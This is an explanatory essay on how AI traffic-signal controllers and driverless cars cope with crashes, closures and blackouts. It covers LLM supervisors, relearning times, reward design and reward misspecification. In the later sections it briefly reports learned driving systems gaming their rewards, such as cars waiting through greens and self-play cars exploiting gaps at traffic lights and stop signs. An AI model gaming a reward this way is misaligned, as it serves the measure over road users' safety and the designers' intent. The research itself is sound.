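A supervisor that handles one crash well may fail when there are problems across a whole city. Driverless taxis provided a test of this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that this caused problems on a day when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the slow responses added to the congestion. Police had to direct traffic at junctions.

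In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and by 5:55 the company had suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

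The effects spread to the emergency services. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

A simple calculation shows why the trouble came on so quickly. If ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 20 a minute. Few requests wait long when 15 arrive each minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are outstanding and a new one waits 15 minutes. The real figures are unknown because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car.

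More staff would not have solved everything. The power cut also took down mobile networks, which remote help depends on, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some of the cars were blocking one another. Somebody would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult for a system that handles each car's request separately. Neighbouring junctions can lock up in the same way, each full of cars trying to get into the other.

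A power cut leaves no traffic lights to supervise, so the closer comparison for signals is a flood, snowstorm or evacuation that closes roads across a city while the lights still work. If a hundred junctions took turns on the machine that ran VLMLight, at 11.5 seconds each, each would get one decision every 19 minutes. A city can add computers faster than it can train operators, but it would pay for capacity it needs only a few days a year. REG-TSC avoids a single queue by giving each junction its own model, but during an emergency each junction still calls GPT-4o Mini, a commercial model in a remote data centre, to write the query for its advice library.

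Waymo reduced the load on the supervisor by giving its cars better information about the road. The company added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Its director of product management told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026) that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

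### What the supervisor is told to achieve

A supervisor also needs an objective. A police officer already has one, mostly unwritten, and knows without instructions that an ambulance matters more than a short queue. A language model's training text includes information about ambulances, but that isn't enough to give it an adequate objective.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *iLLM-TSC*, had GPT-4 review every decision of a controller trained to minimise waiting time at one simulated junction. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 noted the ambulance but misidentified the phase that would serve it. When they added a sequence of reasoning steps to the prompt, it took the ambulance into account but gave the green to the largest stream of traffic for the sake of efficiency, which is the same mistake the waiting-time reward makes. It put the ambulance first only when the prompt contained a list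 of hints, including one that emergency vehicles have priority.

VLMLight's prompt instructs the model to put emergency vehicles first and otherwise to minimise congestion and maximise efficiency. At the half-closed junction described earlier, if no emergency vehicle is present, that instruction favours leaving the westbound drivers with the whole shortfall, as a waiting-time reward would.

REG-TSC's prompt goes further. It includes a warning against sending cars into a nearly full street and a requirement that lanes which have waited too long get their turn, though it doesn't define "too long". Both are sensible responses to known failures of waiting-time rewards, and the designers included them because they had anticipated those failures.

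The system's training also used a numerical reward, which brings back the problem of weights:

$$r = 5\,\frac{q - q'}{q'} + \frac{5 - w}{w + 1}$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the queue lengths before and after the decision, and $w$ is the number of seconds the emergency vehicle waits during the phase. The second term falls from 5 to 0 as $w$ goes from 0 to 5, then falls much more slowly. Making an ambulance wait 30 seconds instead of 10 lowers the reward by 0.35, while shortening a queue from 20 cars to 18 raises it by 0.56. If an ambulance is going to be held up anyway, the reward can therefore be higher when the signal puts the cars first.

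One clear advantage of written instructions over a trained reward is that people can read and change them in minutes. When a road saturates, engineers already switch from keeping delay low to keeping queues from blocking other junctions, and an operator could type the new aim into a prompt during an incident. Someone still has to decide that it is the right aim for that closure, and the model has to interpret the instruction as the operator meant it.

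## Whether a controller can be re-taught before the road reopens

An operator can edit a written instruction in minutes, but a controller trained on a numerical reward has to relearn before it adjusts to a new reward or a newly closed road. Some controllers keep learning while they run the junction, so in principle they could adapt to a crash unaided. The main obstacle is that most roads reopen before such a controller has had enough experience of the new conditions.

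### Seventy-three minutes

Take a controller that stores a value estimate $Q$ for each action in each traffic condition. After every action it compares the estimate with a target, its latest evidence of what the action is worth, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(\text{target} - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is usually small. Alegre et al. (2021), in *Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control*, used 0.1 for a grid of 16 simulated signals. Suppose that green for the westbound road was worth −50 before a crash and is worth −200 now. The first update moves the estimate by 15, to −65, and the second by 13.5. After $n$ updates it is

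$$Q_n = -200 + 150 \times 0.9^n$$

Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates. If the same condition and action recur every 200 seconds, those updates take 4,400 seconds, or about 73 minutes. The calculation is the same if the road stays open and an operator adds a penalty of 150 to the reward.

Several US states publish how long incidents block their highways. The table uses MoDOT's *Average Time to Clear Traffic Incidents* for Missouri, Arkansas Department of Transportation's *TIM Quarterly Report 2025Q3* (2025) and Iowa DOT's *Traffic Management Center Performance Measurements* (2025). The last two columns show how far the example controller would have got with retraining in that time.

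| Place | Time until lanes reopen (minutes) | Updates completed | Estimate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 27.4 (average) | 8 | −135 |
| Kansas City | 31.7 (average) | 9 | −142 |
| Arkansas, crashes | 43 (median) | 12 | −158 |
| Iowa, crashes | 63 (average) | 18 | −177 |
| Rural Interstate 70, Missouri | 77.3 (average) | 23 | −187 |

In England, according to ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* (2026), crews cleared 89.3% of motorway incidents within an hour. All of these figures are for major roads, most of which have no signals, so they are only a rough guide to city streets. Some closures last long enough for relearning. Iowa's list for October 2025 includes a crash that lasted 7 hours and 25 minutes.

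A controller can also change its behaviour well before it has closed 90% of the gap, because its estimate for the bad phase only has to fall below its estimate for the next best one. The closer the two estimates were to begin with, the sooner it switches. If the next best phase is worth −80, the switch takes three updates, or ten minutes. If it is worth −150, the switch takes 11 updates, or 37 minutes.

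A higher learning rate would speed this up. At 0.5, four updates close 90% of the gap, in about 13 minutes. But traffic is noisy, and if single targets vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimate never settles closer than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

This is 0.23σ at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.58σ at 0.5. The controller with the higher rate would respond faster to a few crashes a year but make noisier decisions on every ordinary day.

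### Learning from outdated estimates

The 73 minutes assumes that the target is correct from the first update. Usually it isn't, because the controller builds the target partly from its own estimates:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the traffic condition that follows the action. The reward $r$ is measured after the crash, but $Q(s', a')$ is also an estimate from before it. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* illustrates this with a chain of four states, A to D. The estimate at A depends on the one at B, which depends on the one at C, so a change at D affects the estimate at C first, then B, then A.

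Suppose that the extra cost of the closure appears one decision later, and that both estimates update equally often. Ignoring discounting, the share of the gap still left in the earlier estimate is

$$0.9^n + 0.1\,n \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$$

Bringing this below 10% takes 38 updates, or about 127 minutes at the same pace. One more link raises the total to 52 updates, or nearly three hours.

Neural-network controllers often learn from random samples of a memory of past decisions. A memory of 10,000 decisions, made ten seconds apart, goes back nearly 28 hours. Half an hour after the crash, only 180 of them (1.8%) were made with the road closed. If the controller can't tell decisions made before the closure from those made after it, it learns their average, about −52.7, instead of −200. Deleting the older decisions leaves it with only 180 rather similar examples. A changed reward is easier to handle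 than a closed road, because the program can recalculate the stored rewards but not where the traffic would have gone.

The controller also has to try actions it currently rates poorly. After a crash, the best phase may be one that was rarely useful before, such as green for a side street that now carries the diversion. Alegre et al. had their signals choose at random 5% of the time. With eight phases and a decision every ten seconds, each phase gets 360 × 0.05 ÷ 8 = 2.25 random trials an hour, so 22 updates would take almost ten hours. The controller will reach 22 sooner if its estimates for the other phases fall far enough, but drivers have to sit through those worse phases first.

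The random trials also delay traffic. Suppose 40 cars are moving off on green when the controller gives the blocked approach a green for ten seconds, with three seconds of yellow before and after. Each car waits up to 16 seconds longer, so one trial adds as much as 640 vehicle-seconds of delay.

Each controller must also adapt to its neighbours. When one learns to release more cars, arrivals at the next junction change, and what the controller there had just learned becomes less accurate. Alegre et al. found this to be a minor obstacle on their grid, though they expect it to matter more in complex networks.

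These calculations are rough for a neural network, which adjusts its estimates for many similar conditions at once and can train on the same experience repeatedly. Repetition saves time, but a controller that trains twenty times on one unusual green light learns more about that green light than about the closure.

### The road reopens

The road changes abruptly a second time when the wreck is cleared. In the example, the estimate has fallen to −142 after a 30-minute closure. The controller then needs another 18 updates, which take an hour, to bring it back within 15 of its old value of −50.

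Even an hour is optimistic, because it assumes that the controller uses the westbound green as often as before. While the road was shut, the controller overrated that phase, so it kept choosing it, got poor results and lowered its estimate. Now the estimate is too low and the controller avoids the phase. It gets no new results to correct the estimate until something makes it try the phase again, such as a random trial, a maximum red time or a very long queue.

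Alegre et al. showed how this can happen when traffic patterns alternate. Each signal learned using its own table of estimates and was rewarded for reducing cumulative waiting time. One pattern sent equal traffic west to east and north to south, and the other sent three times as much west to east as north to south. Total traffic stayed the same, and each pattern lasted several hours.

By the end of the first period, total waiting was around 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 under fixed timing, but it rose sharply when the traffic pattern first switched. Signals that observed both the queues and the density of approaching traffic recovered quickly and performed well when the second pattern returned. Signals that observed only queues performed badly again when it returned, because they had overwritten what they had learned about it. With coarser queue measurements (four levels instead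 of ten), waiting after a switch was up to three times as high.

The difference arises because the controller stores separate estimates for two traffic patterns only if they produce different inputs. Otherwise one set of estimates serves both, and learning the new pattern overwrites what was learned about the old one. The queue-only signals did learn faster at first, because they had far fewer conditions to explore. A closure that the sensors can't distinguish from a red light is a more extreme case of the same problem, although these tests changed only the demand and included no road closures.

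### Storing a policy for each situation

The simplest protection is to save a copy of the controller before it starts adapting and restore it when the road reopens. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) describes an automatic version, a program that keeps several partial models of its environment and uses whichever predicts events best. When none predicts well, the program starts a new one.

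Alegre et al. tested the method on a three-by-three grid of traffic signals with two unbalanced traffic patterns. Each signal observed how full its incoming roads were, on a three-level scale, and chose among three ready-made timing plans. Having so few conditions and actions makes a new model quicker to learn.

With this method, the program keeps its model of the open road and can use it again when the road reopens. But if the closure has never happened before, the program has to build a model of it from nothing, at the speeds calculated above. It can reuse that model if the same lane closes again, so the method suits a street that floods every winter better than it suits a collision.

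The program also has to decide when the situation has changed. Suppose a detector raises an alarm after $k$ greens in a row on which unusually few cars leave. If each green has an independent probability $p$ of looking like that, the average number of greens before an alarm is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

On an open road, let $p$ be 5%, to allow for slow lorries, pedestrians and inattentive drivers. A full closure affects every green, and let a partial closure affect half of them. With a green every 90 seconds, the results are:

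| Poor greens required in a row | False alarms on an open road | Delay in detecting a full closure | Average delay in detecting a partial closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 a day | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | About 2 a day | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 3 | One every 9 days | 4.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 4 | One every 175 days | 6 minutes | 45 minutes |

Full closures are easy to detect. For a partial closure, a detector that seldom gives false alarms may respond only after the lane has reopened. A detector that combined evidence from every green phase would do better, but someone would still have to choose its threshold, as with the triggers in Ghanadbashi's OntoDeM. False alarms are also harmful, because the controller then withholds green from a clear road or starts to overwrite good estimates.

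Reports from people can remove much of the guesswork. Of the 3,165 incidents that Iowa's traffic centre recorded in October 2025, roadside patrols found 30%, the driving app Waze supplied 26%, and operators watching cameras found 16%. The controller needs another report when the lane reopens, which people are more likely to forget to send.

### The cost of one small change

Even with ample data, updating the estimates can take a great deal of computing. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked how much work it takes to repair a solved problem after a tiny change. In their set-up, a single action in a single state becomes slightly more likely to lead to one outcome and less likely to lead to another. They proved that, in the worst case, keeping even an approximate value up to date takes computing time of nearly

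$$S \times A \times H$$

per change, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of decisions ahead. That is close to the cost of starting again. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that certain logic problems have no method much faster than trying every combination.

A small change can require this much retraining because its effects spread to earlier states. If one action becomes better, the state where it is available becomes more valuable, which may change the best action in almost every state that leads there.

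A junction with ten lanes and twenty possible queue lengths in each has $20^{10}$ states, about ten trillion. At a billion steps a second, visiting each state once would take nearly three hours. A real controller wouldn't visit them all, since most never occur and a neural network treats similar ones alike. Papadimitriou and Peng present their result as a warning about the worst case, not a prediction for any particular system. They also suggest that restarting may be better than updating, and some existing methods already restart once enough changes have built up.

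Adding a new action turned out to take much less computing time than changing an existing one. The time needed to add one depends on the required accuracy and the number of decisions ahead, not on the number of states. Opening a bus lane to general traffic might count as a new action if the controller had a separate phase for it. A closure instead changes what existing actions do in every state that involves the blocked road.

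### A quick change of reward

If the road stays the same and only the reward changes, there is a way to avoid most of the relearning. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split each value estimate into two parts:

$$r = \phi \cdot w, \qquad Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The features $\phi$ are quantities such as cars' waiting time, and $w$ holds their weights in the reward. The successor features $\psi(s,a)$ predict the discounted total of each quantity after action $a$. A new reward only changes $w$, so the controller can recalculate every value with one multiplication.

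In the earlier example of twelve cars and one ambulance, whichever approach goes second waits an extra 20 seconds. The table shows the effect of raising the ambulance's weight from 1 to 20.

| First green | Cars' extra waiting | Ambulance's extra waiting | Value, equal weights | Value, ambulance weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0 | 20 | −20 | −400 |
| Ambulance | 240 | 0 | −240 | −240 |

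The ambulance goes first as soon as the weight changes, without further training. Barreto and colleagues also store several policies, use the new weights to rate each available action under every policy, and take the action with the highest rating.

The method assumes that actions still have the same effects, but a closure changes them. The old $\psi$ predicts that 30 seconds of green will release about 15 cars from a road that now releases none. As *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, a value depends on both the current policy and how the environment responds to it, and $\psi$ still depends on both after the reward is separated out.

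A partial workaround may exist for a full closure. If the controller has a separate waiting-time feature for each approach, an operator could set the blocked approach's weight to zero, like the zero weight in max-pressure control. In the earlier case of 40 cars behind a crash and 15 on the cross street, the controller would then compare only the predicted cross-street waiting over the next 45 seconds, which is 340 vehicle-seconds with a green and 840 without. Those predictions are still roughly right, so the cross street would get the green. Setting the weight to zero would not help once drivers began to change their routes, because arrivals on the cross street would no longer match $\psi$ either.

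Researchers have tried to extend the method to changed environments. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) describes the problem as open and uses a statistical model, the Gaussian process, to learn new successor features from old ones more efficiently. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) deals with environments that keep changing, where both the features and the predictions have to adapt. This can make learning unstable and cause new knowledge to interfere with old.

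### Learning the reward from a police officer

Inverse reinforcement learning could infer a reward from how a police officer runs the junction, but this would also be slow during an incident. An officer who changes the signal once a minute makes thirty decisions in half an hour, all for one closure, and the road may have reopened by then.

The inference also goes wrong if the program's model of the road is wrong. Suppose the officer gives green to the 15 cars on the cross street while 40 wait behind the wreck. If the program modelled both roads as open and assumed that the officer served the larger weighted queue, it would infer that each driver behind the wreck has less than 15 ÷ 40, or 0.375, of the weight of a driver on the cross street. But the officer may value them equally and know that the 40 can't move. Once the road reopened, a controller using the inferred reward would still give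 that approach too little green time.

*Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) addresses a similar problem in control engineering. When an outside disturbance pushes the demonstrator off course, its behaviour no longer looks optimal, and a purely data-driven method infers the wrong reward. The paper's method estimates the disturbance first and corrects for it, but it assumes that the observer is subject to the same disturbance as the demonstrator, as two similar vehicles side by side might be. A signal controller learning from an officer at a crash does not meet this assumption, because it senses traffic through loops under the road and does not see the crash as the officer does.

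Even perfect data from one road may leave the reward ambiguous. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals. However often the expert repeats the walk, an observer never learns about the other two. Their program therefore chooses the next maze for the expert to demonstrate in:

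$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a maze, $R$ a reward that fits the demonstrations so far, $V^*_{R,T}$ the best possible return and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ the return of policy $\pi$. The program picks the maze where uncertainty about the true reward would reduce the return of even the best single policy the most. In the paper's example, the program had located all the goals and most of the lava after three well-chosen mazes.

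A city could do the same with officers and a traffic simulator, choosing closures that reveal what the officers care about, but it would have to do this before an incident. Correcting a reward through feedback also needs to be done beforehand. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), a person marks unwanted behaviour, the program adds a penalty for it, training resumes, and the person reviews the new behaviour. The tests used a small grid, a simulated highway and a stock-ordering task, where the learner could practise between rounds without delaying real traffic.

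### Training to adapt quickly

Another approach is to train a controller so that it can adapt to new traffic with only a few updates. MetaLight, a method from 2020, trains on many traffic scenarios to find starting parameters that give good results in a new scenario after a little more training. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks* tested it in 2025 at a single simulated junction. Adapting to new traffic took about two minutes of computing, compared with about two hours to train a controller from scratch.

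In five tests with changed demand, MetaLight's travel times were 4% to 22% longer than those of controllers trained for each case. When traffic grew by 30%, its travel times were much shorter than those of an unadapted controller, at 153 seconds against 245 in one test. But quick adaptation was worse than none in another test, where the mix of movements changed and MetaLight's travel time was 96 seconds, against 83 for the unadapted controller.

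The likely reason is the chain of outdated estimates, since a few updates can't carry information back through many decisions. Increasing the number of updates to about three helped a little, but going beyond that made travel times worse.

The study measured how unfamiliar the traffic was by comparing each movement's share of vehicles in training and in testing:

$$D = \sum_i P_{\text{train}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(i)}{P_{\text{test}}(i)}$$

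MetaLight performed well while $D$ was below about 0.12 and did worst at 0.209. If a closure removed all traffic from one movement, $P_{\text{test}}$ would be zero for that movement and $D$ would be infinite, a case the tests did not include. The two-minute figure also excludes the time needed to record traffic under the new conditions, which faster computers would not shorten.

A simulator could supply that experience instead. An operator would enter the closure, and the controller could train on the simulated road while the real junction ran on a fixed plan. With enough computers, two hours of training might shrink to a few minutes. The result would depend on how well the simulator predicted the routes drivers took after hearing about the crash, and those routes are hard to know in the first half hour.

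The planning controller that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 avoids retraining during the incident. Its traffic model learned in advance from 100 hour-long simulated runs on the grid and 296 in Ingolstadt, and its inputs include the position of a blockage and the time since it began or cleared. The controller uses the model to compare signal plans over the next 20 to 60 seconds. It produced the shortest average travel time in every incident scenario, ahead of fixed timing, max-pressure control and five reinforcement-learning methods.

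This controller's model stays fixed while the signals are running. A reopened road only changes its input, so it doesn't have to be retrained. It can respond to a new combination of events it was trained on, but it can't learn a kind of disruption that was missing from its training. The tests also assumed that the controller received immediate notice of each incident and its clearance.

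## Whether any reward can cover every contingency

A reward may have the same limit as a controller's training, because its designer has to decide what to measure before knowing what will happen. In a district with 100 road links, each of which can lose one lane, lose most of its lanes or close completely, there are 300 possible single incidents. Two incidents at once can affect any of 4,950 pairs of links, with nine combinations of severity for each pair, which makes 44,550 cases. Three at once give about 4.4 million. Time of day, weather and who is on the road multiply these numbers. With 24 hours and three kinds of weather, the pairs alone make 3.2 million cases.

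A formula such as total waiting time can be used to calculate a reward in any situation, including accidents and road closures, so designers don't have to write a separate reward for each one, which would be impossible. People disagree about whether the signal behaviour that earns the highest reward is also what those responsible for the road would want.

### Gaps in contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to rewards. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee some situations and decide that terms for others aren't worth the cost of drafting. Some terms would be useless because no court could check the facts. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose, expecting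 to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are largely unavoidable even with good engineering. The designer of a waiting-time reward, for example, may not have foreseen that a street could be closed at its far end, or may have judged this too rare to program.

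People can fill the gaps in a contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible isn't a general solution, because if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, nobody would mind a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot like this must be able to predict which actions the community around it would condemn.

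When its reward doesn't cover a situation, a signal could draw on traffic law and engineering manuals, a police officer or a language model. The manuals rule out green lights for two conflicting streams, but they don't specify how to divide green time after a crash has closed a lane. An officer can decide that, but only after arriving. A language model is available immediately, but in the *iLLM-TSC* experiment GPT-4 needed explicit instructions even to put an ambulance first. Current models are much better. A signal also has less time to decide than a court, which can settle a dispute over payment months after the hurricane that caused it.

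Contract theory also suggests paying less for what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a strong reward for short queues at a signal's detectors can lead the signal to let queues grow where no detector counts them. Weakening the reward would reduce this risk but make the signal somewhat less efficient on ordinary days.

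### Nineteen papers on driverless cars

In the best-known audit of published rewards, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driverless cars published between 2017 and 2020. They examined ten of the papers in detail and developed eight sanity checks for rewards. One check is whether a reward scores a car that stays parked above one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, as everybody would. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher one.

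A reward can easily rank a crash above staying parked without its designer intending it. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for a 10-kilometre trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and deducts 20 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, and staying parked scores zero. Raising the penalty to 1,000 corrects the ranking, but a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres still scores as well by driving as by staying parked, because it earns 1,000 points over that distance and loses 1,000 in the crash. For the reward to favour driving only when crashes are rarer than one in a million kilometres, the penalty has to be 10 million.

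Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even crash rate for all nine rewards. Even the strictest allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of its results. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way can work well in the situations the designers tried and badly in others.

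Later work found some of the same problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most designers still added their objectives together and that none adjusted the reward to the driving context. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that a single total hides the trade-offs between objectives.

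Some developers now train driving software on benchmark scores, which can also omit behaviour that matters. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of simulated drives that were alike except that the car in one drive of each pair went the wrong way, by 8.8 metres on average. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.00002 because the formula gave no weight to direction. Training one system on the score raised its result from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered its compliance with the direction of traffic from 0.980 to 0.967. Another system improved on both measures, so a missing term does not always lead to worse behaviour. A newer version of the benchmark penalises driving the wrong way.

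The check for crashes against parked cars can also be applied to signals. Almost anyone would rather release six cars onto an open road than ten into a closed street, but a junction's waiting-time reward scores the second option higher. The comparison is quick, but only once somebody has thought of the closed street. Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to search by hand for every situation in which a reward encourages bad behaviour, and recommend generating critical situations automatically.

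### A reward for outcomes

The argument from counting assumes that a reward has to deal with events one by one. A designer could instead write it in terms of what happens to travellers:

$$R = -\sum_i u_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is traveller $i$'s delay over the whole trip and $u_i$ is the trip's urgency. The controller maximises $R$ within fixed safety limits. Closures don't appear in the formula because they matter only through their effects on people, so none of the 44,550 pairs needs an entry. The formula also gives sensible results in the earlier examples. Drivers gain nothing by entering a closed street, a tow truck goes first because it shortens everybody's trip, and an ambulance has a high $u_i$.

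Knox and colleagues state the principle as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Shi and Knox (2026) turn it into a procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer lists the aims of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. In their driving example, this replaces "avoid construction" with "minimize time", which also covers crashes and floods.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that simple outcome rewards can work. Its reward for a simulated car is the share of the route completed at each step, reduced for offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the run. The paper compares this with an older reward, Roach, which added up points for speed, position and direction. Roach gave points for standing still at a red light, so some cars learned to wait through the green for the next red.

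With small training batches, the older reward led to a driving score of 34 out of 100 and the new one to 21. With batches four times as large, the older reward led to a score of 2 and the new one to 38, and with 300 million training samples the new reward reached 64. A hand-written planner still did better, at 73, but it had advance information about which of the benchmark's seven kinds of hazard was coming, and special rules for some of them. Listing contingencies can therefore work very well when there are few of them, but a road network has far more than seven kinds.

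### Measuring the outcomes

A signal on the street can't observe a driver's whole trip, but a city could train the controller on whole-trip delay in a simulator and then run it with a fixed policy, which needs no reward. It would still be hard to work out how much each decision contributed to the delay, and a controller that kept learning on the street would need a substitute reward that it could measure there.

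Urgency is harder to measure even in principle. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger going to a drug store, who may need medicine urgently or just want a snack. Unlike an ambulance, a parent driving a sick child to hospital can't transmit the urgency of the trip to the signal.

When designers can't observe an outcome, Shi and Knox suggest measuring its causes. Under their rule, a set of measurements covers an outcome if it includes either the outcome itself or all of its direct causes. On an ordinary day, waiting at the junction may look like the only cause of trip delay that the signal affects, so waiting time covers trip delay. A blocked street ahead also causes delay, and if the designer includes it in the diagram of causes, the method requires measuring the road ahead as well. Otherwise the method produces a waiting-time reward that still doesn't account for the blockage.

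### Setting the weights

Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each minute of delay to an ambulance raises the patient's risk of death by one in 10,000, a minute costs $1,160 and a 20-second wait costs $387. Twelve drivers who each wait 20 seconds lose a total of $1.33 if their time is worth $20 an hour. A reward measured in dollars would therefore favour letting the ambulance go first, without the designer having to choose a separate weight for ambulances.

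Putting a price on drivers' time doesn't settle what to do at the half-closed junction described earlier. If every driver's time has the same price, the cheapest plan leaves the westbound drivers with the whole shortfall. If the price depends on what people would pay to save time, approaches with richer drivers get more green. A city might reject both outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics that individual preferences alone can't produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so a community has to make some collective judgement about its values.

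Shi and Knox set the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes. An engineer might ask whether it is worse for 30 drivers to wait another minute or for one pedestrian to wait another ten. With two outcomes, the engineer only has to find one ratio between the weights, and if each answer halves the possible range, ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. But the result depends on whom the city asks, because commuters and people who live along the diversion route may answer very differently.

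The method also assumes a weighted sum. If the only measure is total delay, 60 drivers who lose a minute each count the same as one who loses an hour. A designer who thinks the hour is worse has to add another measure, such as the longest delay.

### Learning from rare events

Even a good reward is of little use if the policy has never been trained on closures. Simulating each of the 44,550 pairs of incidents once for half an hour, with a decision every ten seconds, would produce about 8 million decisions per junction. Jaeger and colleagues collected 300 million samples in a week on one server, enough to cover every pair 37 times. A whole district takes longer to simulate than one car's surroundings, but this rough comparison suggests that training on every pair is feasible. Covering every set of three incidents once would take 786 million decisions, and for larger combinations the policy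 would have to generalise from simpler ones.

Research on driverless cars offers some encouragement. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a car that learned by imitation and failed to respond properly to a vehicle stopping ahead because such moments were too rare in its training data. Software trained in a simulator among copies of itself learned to slow down and steer around the vehicle. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), cars trained this way with a simple reward hardly ever caused a collision in traffic like that in their training, but coping with unfamiliar drivers is a separate problem. GigaFlow, one system that copes with them well, trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres with many different reward weights.

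Cars trained by self-play can still exploit gaps in the reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that their cars learned to game the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A car that drives past a stop sign at an empty junction delays and injures nobody, so a reward based only on delay and collisions does not penalise it. A designer who wants cars to stop there has to include obeying the law in the reward.

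The results for traffic signals are less encouraging. In the T-REX experiments, training on incidents brought no consistent benefit. But those controllers had no input indicating incidents, so the results don't show how well an outcome reward could work with better information.

### Crossing a solid line to pass a crash

Designers can also rank objectives or make some rules unbreakable, instead of adding all the objectives into one total. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested a form of ranking on a car whose lane is blocked. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it in situations like this.

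No single penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road works well both behind a crash and on an open road. Suppose a car earns 60 points for reaching its destination and must drive 20 metres on the wrong side to pass a crash. If the penalty is 4 points per metre, passing loses 80 points, so the car waits behind the crash until the road clears. If the penalty is 0.4 points per metre, passing loses 8 points and the car goes round. But with the lower penalty, it would also cross the line on an open road to overtake a slow driver whenever that gained more than 8 points.

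Strictly ranking the goals has the same problem. If staying in lane ranks above reaching the destination, the car stays behind the crash, but if it ranks below, the car will cross the line to save a second. If minimising collision risk ranked above everything else, the car would stay parked and a traffic signal would stay red in every direction.

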